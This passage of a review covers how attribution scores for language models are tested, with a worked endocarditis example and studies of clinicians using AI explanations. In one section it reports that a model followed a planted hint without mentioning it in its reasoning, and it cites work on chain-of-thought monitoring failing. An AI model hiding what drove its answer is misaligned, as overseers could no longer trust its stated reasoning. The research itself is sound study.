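Removal tests can also favour a narrow explanation. *DMDIntel* reports that, on a dataset of hateful posts, integrated gradients picked out explicit slurs but missed less obvious words that mattered in context. Removing the slurs still caused large falls in accuracy. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that some tests remove more information for one method than for another, and proposes a correction.

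In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test for image classifiers called ROAR (remove and retrain). It removes the top-scoring features from every training example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Since the new model was trained on inputs with gaps, a fall should reflect lost information rather than the unfamiliarity of damaged inputs. Many popular attribution methods did no better than choosing the features to remove at random.

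But the scores were computed for the original model, not the retrained one. If reviews usually contain both "excellent" and "superb", and the original model relied on "excellent", a new model trained with "excellent" masked can learn to use "superb" instead. Its accuracy would hardly fall, even though the scores were right that the original relied on "excellent". Retraining a large language model for every attribution method would also be far too expensive.

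A year earlier, Julius Adebayo and colleagues had tested attribution methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. If a method's scores hardly change, they can't depend on what the network learned. Some methods for images failed, producing much the same picture as before, with the outlines of objects highlighted. Although failing this test is serious, passing it proves little, because random weights turn a language model's outputs into nonsense, and methods that calculate scores from those outputs will therefore nearly always pass.

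### What a high R² rewards

The R² figures for SPEX and ProxySPEX also come mostly from prompts that no user would send, which can be a problem. For example, a model's output might be 1 point for each of ten sentences present in the prompt, plus a bonus of 10 if all ten are present. The intact prompt would then get 20.

The best additive fit over all 1,024 selections has an R² of 0.96, but it predicts about 10 for the intact prompt, half the real output. It also predicts that removing any one sentence will lower the output by about 1 point, when the real drop is 11. R² is high despite these errors because the intact prompt is only one of the 1,024 cases.

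Defenders of R² can reply that prompts close to the original can also miss sentences the model uses. When two sentences are redundant, only removing both shows that the model was using them. A good R² on new masks is also evidence of a real pattern in the model's behaviour, and some patterns carry over to normal text, as the synonym test on the trolley puzzle showed.

This is a good reason to vary the masks, but not to rely on one average over all of them. An analyst could report R² separately for prompts with one or two features missing and for prompts with half missing. In the ten-sentence example, the problem would be clear from the first R².

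A test can also share assumptions with a method it evaluates. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that removing the top-scoring passage resembles how leave-one-out methods calculate scores, while predicting the effects of random removals resembles how ContextCite is fitted. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, removing the top-scoring passage caused larger falls for AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, on all three main datasets, and ContextCite was better at predicting the effects of random removals. With Llama 3, though, ContextCite did better on both tests, so a method does not always do best on the test it resembles.

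### Scores for features inside GPT-2

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used edits whose effect on sentiment was known in advance. They either deleted the only emotional word from a sentence or added an emotional clause to a neutral one, and ran 100 pairs of original and edited sentences through GPT-2 Small.

They scored internal features instead of words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many simpler signals, to get 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2. They then trained a classifier to predict sentiment from these features and used SHAP to explain the classifier. They tested whether the features whose activity had changed got higher scores than randomly chosen ones, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one. Guessing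 gives an AUROC of 0.5.

SHAP reached 0.792 for added sentiment but only 0.520 for deleted sentiment. The deletions did affect GPT-2's output, since the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. Part of the gap could also come from scoring the edited sentence, where a deleted word's features may no longer be active.

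The study provides little evidence about masking words in a current model's prompt. It covers one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on one task. It also switches off internal signals rather than removing words, and its scores explain the added classifier, not GPT-2's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed acknowledge that the results may not generalise.

In one study, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed fairly well with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the measured effects of changing the features. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore not good evidence that any of them is right.

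### When the model already knows the answer

If you ask a model which country Oslo is in and give it a document that says Oslo is the capital of Norway, removing that sentence won't change the answer, because the model learned the fact in training. The sentence scores close to zero even though it fully supports the answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports a similar effect on generated biographies, where removing the most important sentences did limited damage because models could write plausible text from memory.

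Trinh and colleagues created this situation deliberately by fine-tuning three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. For each of 1,987 questions, they assembled six passages, three based on those texts and three based on texts left out of the fine-tuning. They ran ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other attribution methods before and after fine-tuning and compared the rankings.

Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. The measure gives most weight to first place, so swapping the top two passages in otherwise identical rankings would lower the score to about 0.5. But two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.3, so the lowest results are barely better than chance.

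The best attempt to use the scores to identify passages from the fine-tuning texts was 52% correct, where guessing gives 50%. If only the learned passages' scores had dropped, accuracy should have been much higher. A passage can score low because the model already knows its content, because another passage repeats it, or because it is irrelevant, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Trinh and colleagues argue that the changed rankings are a failure because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whatever the model has learned. That is reasonable if the goal is to find evidence, but if the goal is to find what affected the output, a lower score is correct if the fine-tuned model no longer needs the passage.

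### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose someone asks for a hotel and mentions a budget of $100 a night. The model reasons that the Grand is too expensive for a $100 budget and recommends the Harbour Inn. If an analyst masks the budget in the request but keeps the reasoning, the model still recommends the Harbour Inn, because the reasoning repeats the budget. The budget in the request therefore gets a score close to zero, even though it decided the answer.

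Including the reasoning in the scored text doesn't solve this. Removing the budget makes the phrase "at $100" very improbable, so the sentence stating the budget scores high, but it would score high even if the model had mentioned the budget but not used it. A model that was never given the budget would have written different reasoning.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, showed that this indirect influence can be large. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and chose 40 cases in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and had the model continue from there 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring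 Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, describe how a patient's age could similarly bias many steps of a diagnosis.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) keeps the original reasoning and traces influence through it. The method scores the influence of all earlier text on each generated sentence, multiplies the scores along each path, and adds the results. If the hotel recommendation takes 0.1 of its influence directly from the budget and 0.9 from the reasoning, and the reasoning takes 0.8 of its influence from the budget, the budget's total influence is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The paper reports average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% over methods that count only direct influence, which is 0.1 in this example. The method sets negative scores to zero, so it discards any evidence that a word made the answer less likely. It also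 adds paths without allowing for interactions, so it is poorly suited to double negatives.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, which removes each prompt sentence and each reasoning step once and measures the effect on every later step. For 20 prompt sentences and 80 steps of output, about 100 runs give 4,760 scores. Wei and colleagues keep the reasoning fixed because they want to explain the particular text a user saw and because generating new reasoning takes far more compute. But reasoning is often repetitive. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that removing or paraphrasing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps.

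A fixed response has the advantage of removing random variation. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) feed a model the same response after two versions of a prompt, one with a misleading suggestion and one without, and compare the next-token probabilities at each position. This reveals small shifts in wording that would be hard to spot by comparing two freshly written answers. However, this comparison doesn't measure how often the suggestion would change the final answer.

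### How to reduce these problems

One way to deal with text damaged by masking is to fine-tune the model on masked inputs, as a method called F-Fidelity does. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests a changed model instead of the one people use. The method also takes hours for each dataset. Masking whole sentences, a few at a time, takes no extra computation, but it gives less detail and can miss redundancy.

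An analyst can check whether the choice of filler matters by running the same analysis with two different fillers for the masked words. The results are more trustworthy if they agree, and the analyst should report both if they differ. Any removal test should also remove random sets of features of the same size for comparison. The analyst can treat a negated claim as one feature by masking the whole clause, and can run a separate test that reverses the claim if the question is what reversing it does.

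An easy way to check for prior knowledge is to ask the question without any documents. If the answer stays the same, low scores for the documents mean little. One can also replace Oslo with an invented town, so the model has to rely on the text.

For reasoning models, the best approach is to measure both the direct and the total effect of masking words. Suppose the model recommends the Harbour Inn 95% of the time with the full prompt, 93% with the budget masked and the old reasoning kept, and 40% when it reasons again without the budget. The direct effect is 2 percentage points and the total effect is 55. Rauba and colleagues already compare fresh answers, but with 98 sentences and 20 answers for each, measuring the total effect would take 1,960 full responses. An analyst who can't generate that many can use the fixed-reasoning results to choose a few sentences, add any that the reasoning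 repeats, and generate new answers only for those.

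## Checking a language model's diagnosis with attribution

Suppose a doctor gives a language model this short note and asks for the likeliest diagnosis:

> The patient has a fever. He has a new heart murmur. He denies chest pain. He is unemployed.

The model's answer is endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. The doctor wants to know which findings led to that answer and whether the man's employment status influenced it. The note and all the numbers about it are invented for illustration.

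### Choosing the contrast and the features

The doctor first has to choose a rival diagnosis, because the explanation depends on the alternative. Fever would separate endocarditis from aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, since both can cause a murmur. Here the rival is influenza, which can also cause a fever, so the murmur separates the two. $v$ is the log-probability of "endocarditis" minus the log-probability of "influenza", so positive values favour endocarditis.

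Each feature should be a whole finding, such as "He denies chest pain". Masking only "denies" would leave "He ____ chest pain", which adds a symptom the patient denied, just as deleting "not" reversed the sentence about the contract's renewal. Masking the whole sentence leaves chest pain unmentioned. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) also masks whole findings.

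Four findings allow only 16 selections, so the doctor can run them all:

| Main findings kept | Nothing else | "Denies chest pain" | "Unemployed" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | −2.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| fever | −3 | −3.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| murmur | −1 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| fever and murmur | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

### Single scores and the pair

The Shapley values are 3 for the murmur, 1 for the fever, 1 for being unemployed and −0.5 for denying chest pain. They add up to 4.5, the difference between the full note (2.5) and the empty one (−2).

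Without the fever, the output is −0.5 and the model's diagnosis switches from endocarditis to influenza. Removing the employment sentence instead gives an output of 1.5, so the diagnosis is still endocarditis. These scores nevertheless rate the fever and the man's unemployment as equally important.

The interaction between fever and murmur explains the difference. From the first column, it is

$$2-(-3)-(-1)+(-2)=4$$

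The other three columns also give 4, so this interaction doesn't depend on the other two sentences. Real outputs would be less regular. Alone, the fever lowers the output by 1 and the murmur raises it by 1. Together they add another 4, and the output never favors endocarditis without both. That makes medical sense, because most fevers have other causes and many murmurs are harmless, but a fever with a new murmur is a classic warning sign of endocarditis.

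### Editing the note

The doctor can now check these results on complete notes, with each finding replaced by its opposite or by a neutral alternative:

| Edit | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 2.5 |
| normal temperature instead of fever | −0.2 |
| normal heart sounds instead of a murmur | −3.4 |
| normal temperature and normal heart sounds | −2.4 |
| "He is an accountant" instead of "He is unemployed" | 1.6 |
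| "He is out of work" instead of "He is unemployed" | 2.4 |

The interaction between fever and murmur is now 2.5 + 0.2 + 3.4 − 2.4 = 3.7, close to the 4 from masking, so gaps in the text didn't cause it. Giving the man a job lowers the output by 0.9. Rewording "unemployed" lowers it by only 0.1, so the model seems to respond to his employment status and not just to the wording.

The doctor can conclude that, on this note, the model ranked endocarditis above influenza mainly because the fever and the murmur occurred together. The patient's unemployment also pushed the model toward endocarditis but didn't decide the answer. An effect of that size could decide a closer case, so it is worth testing on other notes.

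The scores don't show why unemployment affects the model's diagnosis. The model may associate unemployment with injecting drugs, a real risk factor for endocarditis. To test this, the doctor could add "He has never injected drugs" and see whether the effect of unemployment disappears.

The scores also don't show that the patient has endocarditis. An output of 2.5 means the model gives one word about 12 times the probability of another, not that the odds of the man having the disease are 12 to 1. He needs blood cultures and a heart scan whatever the scores are.

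Comparing only two diagnoses can also miss a shift to a third. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) removes one symptom at a time from the input of a fine-tuned classifier and checks which diagnosis gains probability. If removing the murmur made the model switch to a broken ankle, something would be wrong with the model, but the contrast with influenza wouldn't reveal it.

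Finally, attribution can only score what is in the note. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), generative models discussed a case while the researchers' system edited the case's findings. On hospital records, inserting a new finding shifted the diagnostic probability by a median of 0.163, while other kinds of edit had only minor effects. The figure is rough because the system made only 90 such insertions, but it suggests that the most useful question may be about a test that hasn't been done yet.

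### Interaction scores on 900 cases

Liao and colleagues followed much the same procedure with five generative models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used 500 synthetic patients from a dataset called DDXPlus and 400 cases based on published case reports. Each model picked the letter of a diagnosis from a list. The researchers scored eight findings for each synthetic patient and six sentences for each case report, ran every combination, and calculated Möbius coefficients for groups of up to three.

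Their $v$ is the log-probability of the correct diagnosis minus that of its closest rival. The closest rival can change as findings are added or removed, and this alone can create interactions. Suppose the correct diagnosis is bronchitis, and it starts with the same score as pneumonia and asthma. One finding adds 2 to pneumonia, another adds 2 to asthma, and neither affects bronchitis. Bronchitis then trails its closest rival by 2 with either finding or with both, so the interaction is −2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 2, although the findings don't interact in the score of any one diagnosis. Naming one rival in advance, as in the endocarditis case, avoids this.

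For the synthetic patients, the researchers added up the absolute values of all coefficients of at least 0.5. Single findings supplied 18.0% of the total, pairs 27.5% and groups of three 54.4%. Groups of three supplied the most because there are more of them, since eight findings form 56 such groups. The average effect in this set was larger for single findings than for groups of three (2.98 against 2.16), so the 18.0% is not the share of a diagnosis that single findings explain.

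A large interaction can reflect sound medical reasoning, as with the fever and murmur, so Liao and colleagues sorted the interactions by whether each finding supports the diagnosis, supports a rival diagnosis or is absent. Five medically trained reviewers then judged 130 of the large interactions from the synthetic patients, without knowing which model each came from or how the software had labelled it. They accepted 111 as clinically valid, called 8 questionable and rejected 11.

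All 11 rejected interactions were among the 20 that the software had flagged for misusing a negated or absent finding. In some, "no recent travel" increased the support for an asthma attack or for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. In others, details about a rash that the patient might not have had supported an inguinal hernia. Single-feature scores would have found none of the 11, and scores for pairs would have found only four. But this comparison favours groups of three, because the researchers drew the interactions for review from a search that included such groups.

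Some suspicious interactions, including most of BioMistral's, came from the way the researchers removed findings. When they replaced a hidden finding with "not specified" instead of deleting it, the number of suspicious interactions per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen.

An interaction that makes no medical sense may still have little effect on the diagnosis. In a follow-up on 86 synthetic patients, Liao and colleagues edited the travel finding in cases where it had scored high and the model had been right. These edits made a substantial difference 11.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% where the finding had scored low. They changed the rank of the correct diagnosis only 0.7% of the time.

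A family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, mattered much more. Removing it from one case lowered Qwen's preference for that diagnosis by 9.50, though the diagnosis still ranked first. In another test, with BioMistral, removing it lowered the preference by 6.13 and the diagnosis lost first place. The models gave family history too much weight. Testing only a list of irrelevant details would have missed this error, because family history is relevant to the disease.

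The case reports describe real patients, so researchers have calculated interaction scores for real diagnoses. But the reviewers judged only interactions from synthetic patients. No published study appears to test interaction scores for a generative model on routine patient records or in live care. Butler and colleagues give diagnosis as a reason to develop ProxySPEX, but their four main test datasets contain no clinical text.

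Two related studies use other kinds of model. *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026) examines pairs of clinical signs in a statistical model for APDS, a rare immune disorder. A clinical expert helped judge whether the interactions were plausible. *MultiSHAP* (2025) measures interactions between words and parts of an image. In one correct diagnosis of Cornelia de Lange syndrome from an image of a face, the question interacted most strongly with the areas around the eyes and upper lip, where the syndrome has visible signs. In an incorrect diagnosis, the strongest interactions were with less informative areas. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the scores would work on a written note.

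### Single scores on real clinical notes

Single-feature scores have been tested more on real clinical notes. *EpiScreen* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned generative models to tell epilepsy from psychogenic seizures, which look similar but need different treatment. It used notes on 3,451 patients from a public hospital database and 10,182 patients from the University of Minnesota. The model had to answer with one of two labels, so each diagnosis had a single alternative to compare it with.

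They calculated integrated gradients for whole sentences, because doctors interpret a sign like tongue biting in context and no single sign settles the diagnosis. In one patient's note, the highest-scoring sentence described 45 minutes of fluttering in the left eye and movements of the left arm, which fits epilepsy. The sentence ranked tenth mentioned a childhood head injury. The ten scores ranged only from 0.78 to 0.95, so their order means little.

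Zhou and colleagues then added up the top ten sentences' scores within each of eleven categories, such as psychiatric history and test results. They take the totals as a sign that the model weighs clusters of related evidence, much as a neurologist does. But adding up single-sentence scores can't show whether the model combines the sentences, and a category can get a high total by having more sentences in the top ten. Four neurologists later used the highlighted sentences alongside the model's predictions, but that experiment measured their diagnoses, not whether the highlighting was correct.

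A different kind of attribution works on signals inside a generative model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model suggested what to ask a patient who might have pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances, and the researchers traced this suggestion to an internal signal for pre-eclampsia. When they suppressed the signal, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of a rival diagnosis. This is good evidence that the signal affected the output, though it is one case and the method requires access to the network.

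Other studies concern classifiers, which output a label rather than text. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) compared six attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, on a ModernBERT classifier. Given text generated from patients' scans, test results and other data, the classifier distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with 72% accuracy.

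The six methods can disagree, so the researchers trained another network to combine their scores into one explanation. They also tried adding a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Xie and Al-Moubayed used on GPT-2. They judged the explanations mainly by how concentrated the scores were and how little the scores changed when the input or the classifier's activity changed slightly. On one measure of instability, the combined explanation for Alzheimer's patients scored 1.6 with the autoencoder and 5.1 without it.

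That improvement is weak evidence that the explanations are right. The training objective for the combining network included the same measures of stability and concentration, so the network should do well on them. A method that gave every patient the same scores would be perfectly stable but useless. The researchers also had ChatGPT-5.1 interpret the highest-scoring tokens. Its interpretations showed clearer medical patterns with the autoencoder, but this tests whether the tokens look meaningful, not whether the classifier used them. Mamalakis and colleagues leave evaluation by clinicians to future work.

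*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) scores medical concepts inside ClinicalBERT, a classifier that predicts from hospital notes whether a patient will die. Suppressing concepts related to mortality made the predictions worse, while suppressing concepts that reflected artefacts in the data made them better, so the scores helped to separate useful signals from harmful ones. Palliative care had one of the largest positive scores, but doctors order it for patients they expect to die, so the classifier's predictions may partly reflect a judgement the doctors had already made.

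Some medical software uses SHAP and a language model together without explaining the language model. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, SHAP scores explain a separate model that predicts whether a patient will return to the emergency department, and the language model only puts the scores into words. A clinician who reads such an explanation should know which model it describes.

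### Details that should not change the advice

Published tests have used details like the employment sentence in the endocarditis note. *Robust or Suggestible?* varies a patient's employment, housing, insurance and other social details to see whether two models change their predictions of drug side effects. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) adds repeated findings, paraphrases or irrelevant text to a case without changing its correct diagnosis. These additions changed the final outcome in 8.3–31.7% of cases, and a system built to manage the evidence reduced that to 1.1–3.8%.

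In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied how other variations in patients' messages affect a generative model's treatment advice. Zewe's MIT article about the study, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reports that typos, extra white space and colourful language can make the advice less accurate.

A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five generative models with ten physicians. GPT-4o first rewrote cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound more expressive or more uncertain. The models and physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original case.

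On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the patient sounded more expressive, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9. MedGemma-27B was the least accurate on the original cases, but its accuracy never fell by more than 3.6 points. These are older models, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

A rewrite might have changed the medical content by accident, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after the rewrite. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across the four kinds of rewrite and Qwen lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' steadiness was expected because the researchers selected these cases for it, but the selection did not force the models to do worse. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that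 two versions can lead to the same yes-or-no advice and still differ medically.

Attribution should catch some of these faults. If a sentence about employment affects the output, masking that sentence will usually reveal the effect. But tone is spread over a whole message, so masking one excited word leaves the tone of the rest unchanged. And when a rewrite has removed the patient's gender, there is no word to mask. In these cases, the doctor has to write a second version of the message and compare the answers.

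The second version can still be part of an attribution analysis if tone counts as a feature with two states, plain and expressive. In the endocarditis case, the doctor could run all 16 selections in both tones, for 32 runs in total. The scores would show whether an expressive tone shifts every diagnosis by the same amount or, more worryingly, weakens the joint effect of the fever and murmur.

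## Whether attributions improve clinical decisions

An accurate attribution may not improve a doctor's diagnoses. Researchers test whether attributions help by showing them to some clinicians and not to others, then comparing the two groups' decisions.

The best-known experiment of this kind is an earlier one on an image model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For most cases the clinicians also saw a model's predictions. About half of them also saw explanations that highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

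Some of the predictions were deliberately biased. One version gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Clinicians had a chance to notice the problem because the highlighting could fall on areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed their accuracy.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
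|---|---|
| standard predictions | +2.9 |
| standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 |
| biased predictions | −11.3 |
| biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore neither establishes a useful effect nor rules one out, since 7.2 points would be more than half of the loss. Clinicians who saw the biased model with explanations still did much worse than they would have with no model.

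### Trust, accuracy and catching errors

Explanations can affect how much clinicians trust a model, how well they perform when it is right, and how often they notice its errors. A study that measures only one of these effects can mislead readers about the others.

Overall accuracy combines clinicians' accuracy when the model is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that clinicians are right 85% of the time when the model is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. An explanation makes them more inclined to agree with the model, which changes these figures to 90% and 30%. If the model is right in 90% of cases, overall accuracy rises from 81.5% to 84%, even though the clinicians have become worse at catching errors. If the model is right in only 70% of cases, overall accuracy falls from 74.5% to 72%. The same explanation can therefore look helpful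 in one hospital and harmful in another if the model's accuracy differs between them.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps of medical images highly for trust and understandability. It also describes an experiment in which 118 people saw one of three kinds of explanation: LIME scores, relevance propagation, or a counterfactual image altered to change the model's prediction. The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, which is some support for preferring direct tests to scores. But the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust is a benefit only when the model is reliable.

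The same review reports a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with a heatmap added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further increase with the heatmap was not statistically significant.

Some studies can't measure whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the model's advice was correct in every case, so an explanation that persuaded clinicians to agree with anything would have done well. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend that future work include different types of errors.

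The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions without explanations, supposedly from a new AI product, as they read 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. Errors at that rate, after a run of correct answers, may not resemble ordinary practice. Still, readers could have regained a lot of accuracy from an explanation that reliably exposed wrong advice.

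### Clinicians working with a fallible language model

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the scores of 50 physicians working through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access could have gained from following it more often. A persuasive explanation might have helped, but the trial didn't test this because it varied only access to the model, not the form of its answers.

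In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the form of the explanation. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked them for a diagnosis in their own words. A control group of 24 had no help. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an older model, with its errors left in. The advice came in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

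The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the control group and 7.2 points above those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The figures on how often radiologists followed the advice don't fully support that conclusion. Each range in the table covers cases with a correct explanation and cases with an incorrect one. With step-by-step reasoning, a wrong diagnosis never came with a correct explanation, so the table gives only one figure for those cases.

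| Format | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| diagnosis only | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| list of five | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| step-by-step reasoning | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. The reasoning seemed protective only compared with the list, and that comparison is uncertain because the number of cases with wrong advice differed between formats. When the diagnosis was correct but the reasoning contained errors, radiologists still followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound. This suggests that they did not check the reasoning closely.

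Part of the 7.2-point advantage may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, a difference of one case in 20. Spitzer and colleagues tried to allow for this with a regression that controlled for whether the advice was correct, and it still favoured step-by-step reasoning. When they kept only the cases on which every format was right or every format was wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this analysis excludes the cases where the model's help mattered most.

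The radiologists in the three groups found the advice about equally helpful, but their accuracy differed, so asking clinicians which format they like would have been a poor way to choose one.

### What a trial of feature scores would need

These results may not hold for feature scores, because step-by-step reasoning is text that the model writes, while a masking score measures how the model's output changes when part of the input is hidden. But doctors may find it harder to dispute a score beside "murmur" than a sentence containing a medical mistake.

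In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses with advice from a deep-learning model and a list of how much each feature had contributed to that advice. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the clinicians. If clinicians make the same decisions with the same confidence when the scores are shuffled, they are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content. Ten cases are too few to settle much, but any trial of feature scores could include shuffled scores as a control.

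A trial for a language model could compare four displays: the diagnosis alone, single scores, single scores with the largest interactions, and shuffled scores. It would need many cases in which the model is wrong. Suppose clinicians accept 30% of wrong diagnoses, as in Spitzer and colleagues' study, and good scores would reduce that to 20%. Detecting this difference with 80% power would take about 290 judgements of wrong diagnoses per group. If each clinician saw four wrong diagnoses, each group would need at least 73 clinicians, and more in practice because one person's answers tend to be similar. The groups in Spitzer and colleagues' study had 23 to 30.

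For attributions to improve clinical decisions, the scores must also be able to reveal the model's errors. If the model chose the wrong diagnosis because it relied on the patient's employment, a score might reveal that. But if it relied on the right findings and weighed them badly, the scores would look sensible and could make the error more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce overreliance and can occasionally increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

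Even a good result on written cases might not hold in real consultations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of diagnostic language models have used fixed cases or structured tasks. A doctor seeing a patient is still gathering information and has less time to study a table of interactions.

### Validation, simpler models or explanations

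*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant. The doctor has to guess which, and will tend to assume that the model relied on what a doctor would have looked for. Scores for text have a similar limitation, since a high score for "fever" doesn't show whether the model used the word appropriately.

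They would rather rely on thorough validation, which means testing the model's accuracy on patients it has not seen, including patients from other hospitals. Medicine already uses some drugs whose mechanisms are only partly understood, because trials have shown that they work. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published two years later, is good evidence for this position. The explanations did little to protect clinicians from the biased model, but checking its accuracy separately for patients over 80 would have revealed the bias before any clinician saw a prediction.

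Validation has limits too, because it measures average performance over a group. If a model is right for 95% of similar patients, a doctor still can't tell from that figure whether it is right about the current one. Validation also covers only the groups and variations that someone thought to examine. For instance, testing a model on plainly written notes would not show how an expressive tone affects its treatment advice.

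Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, objects to pairing an opaque model with an explanation. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model. Otherwise, the explanation is sometimes wrong, and users can't tell when. The surrogate SPEX produced for long film reviews has this problem, since its R² was 0.71.

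Rudin's alternative is a model simple enough for people to read, such as a short list of rules or a points score. She disputes the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often small or absent for structured data with meaningful features. In one of her examples, three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

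Her evidence is weaker for free text and images, where the raw inputs are words and pixels. For clinical notes, a partial solution is to have a language model extract the findings and a readable model calculate the diagnosis from them. The doctor could check each extracted finding against the note, and an interaction such as fever with a new murmur would appear as an explicit rule. But someone has to build and validate a readable model for each set of diagnoses, and the system would ignore any finding that model didn't include. A general-purpose language model is attractive largely because it avoids both restrictions.

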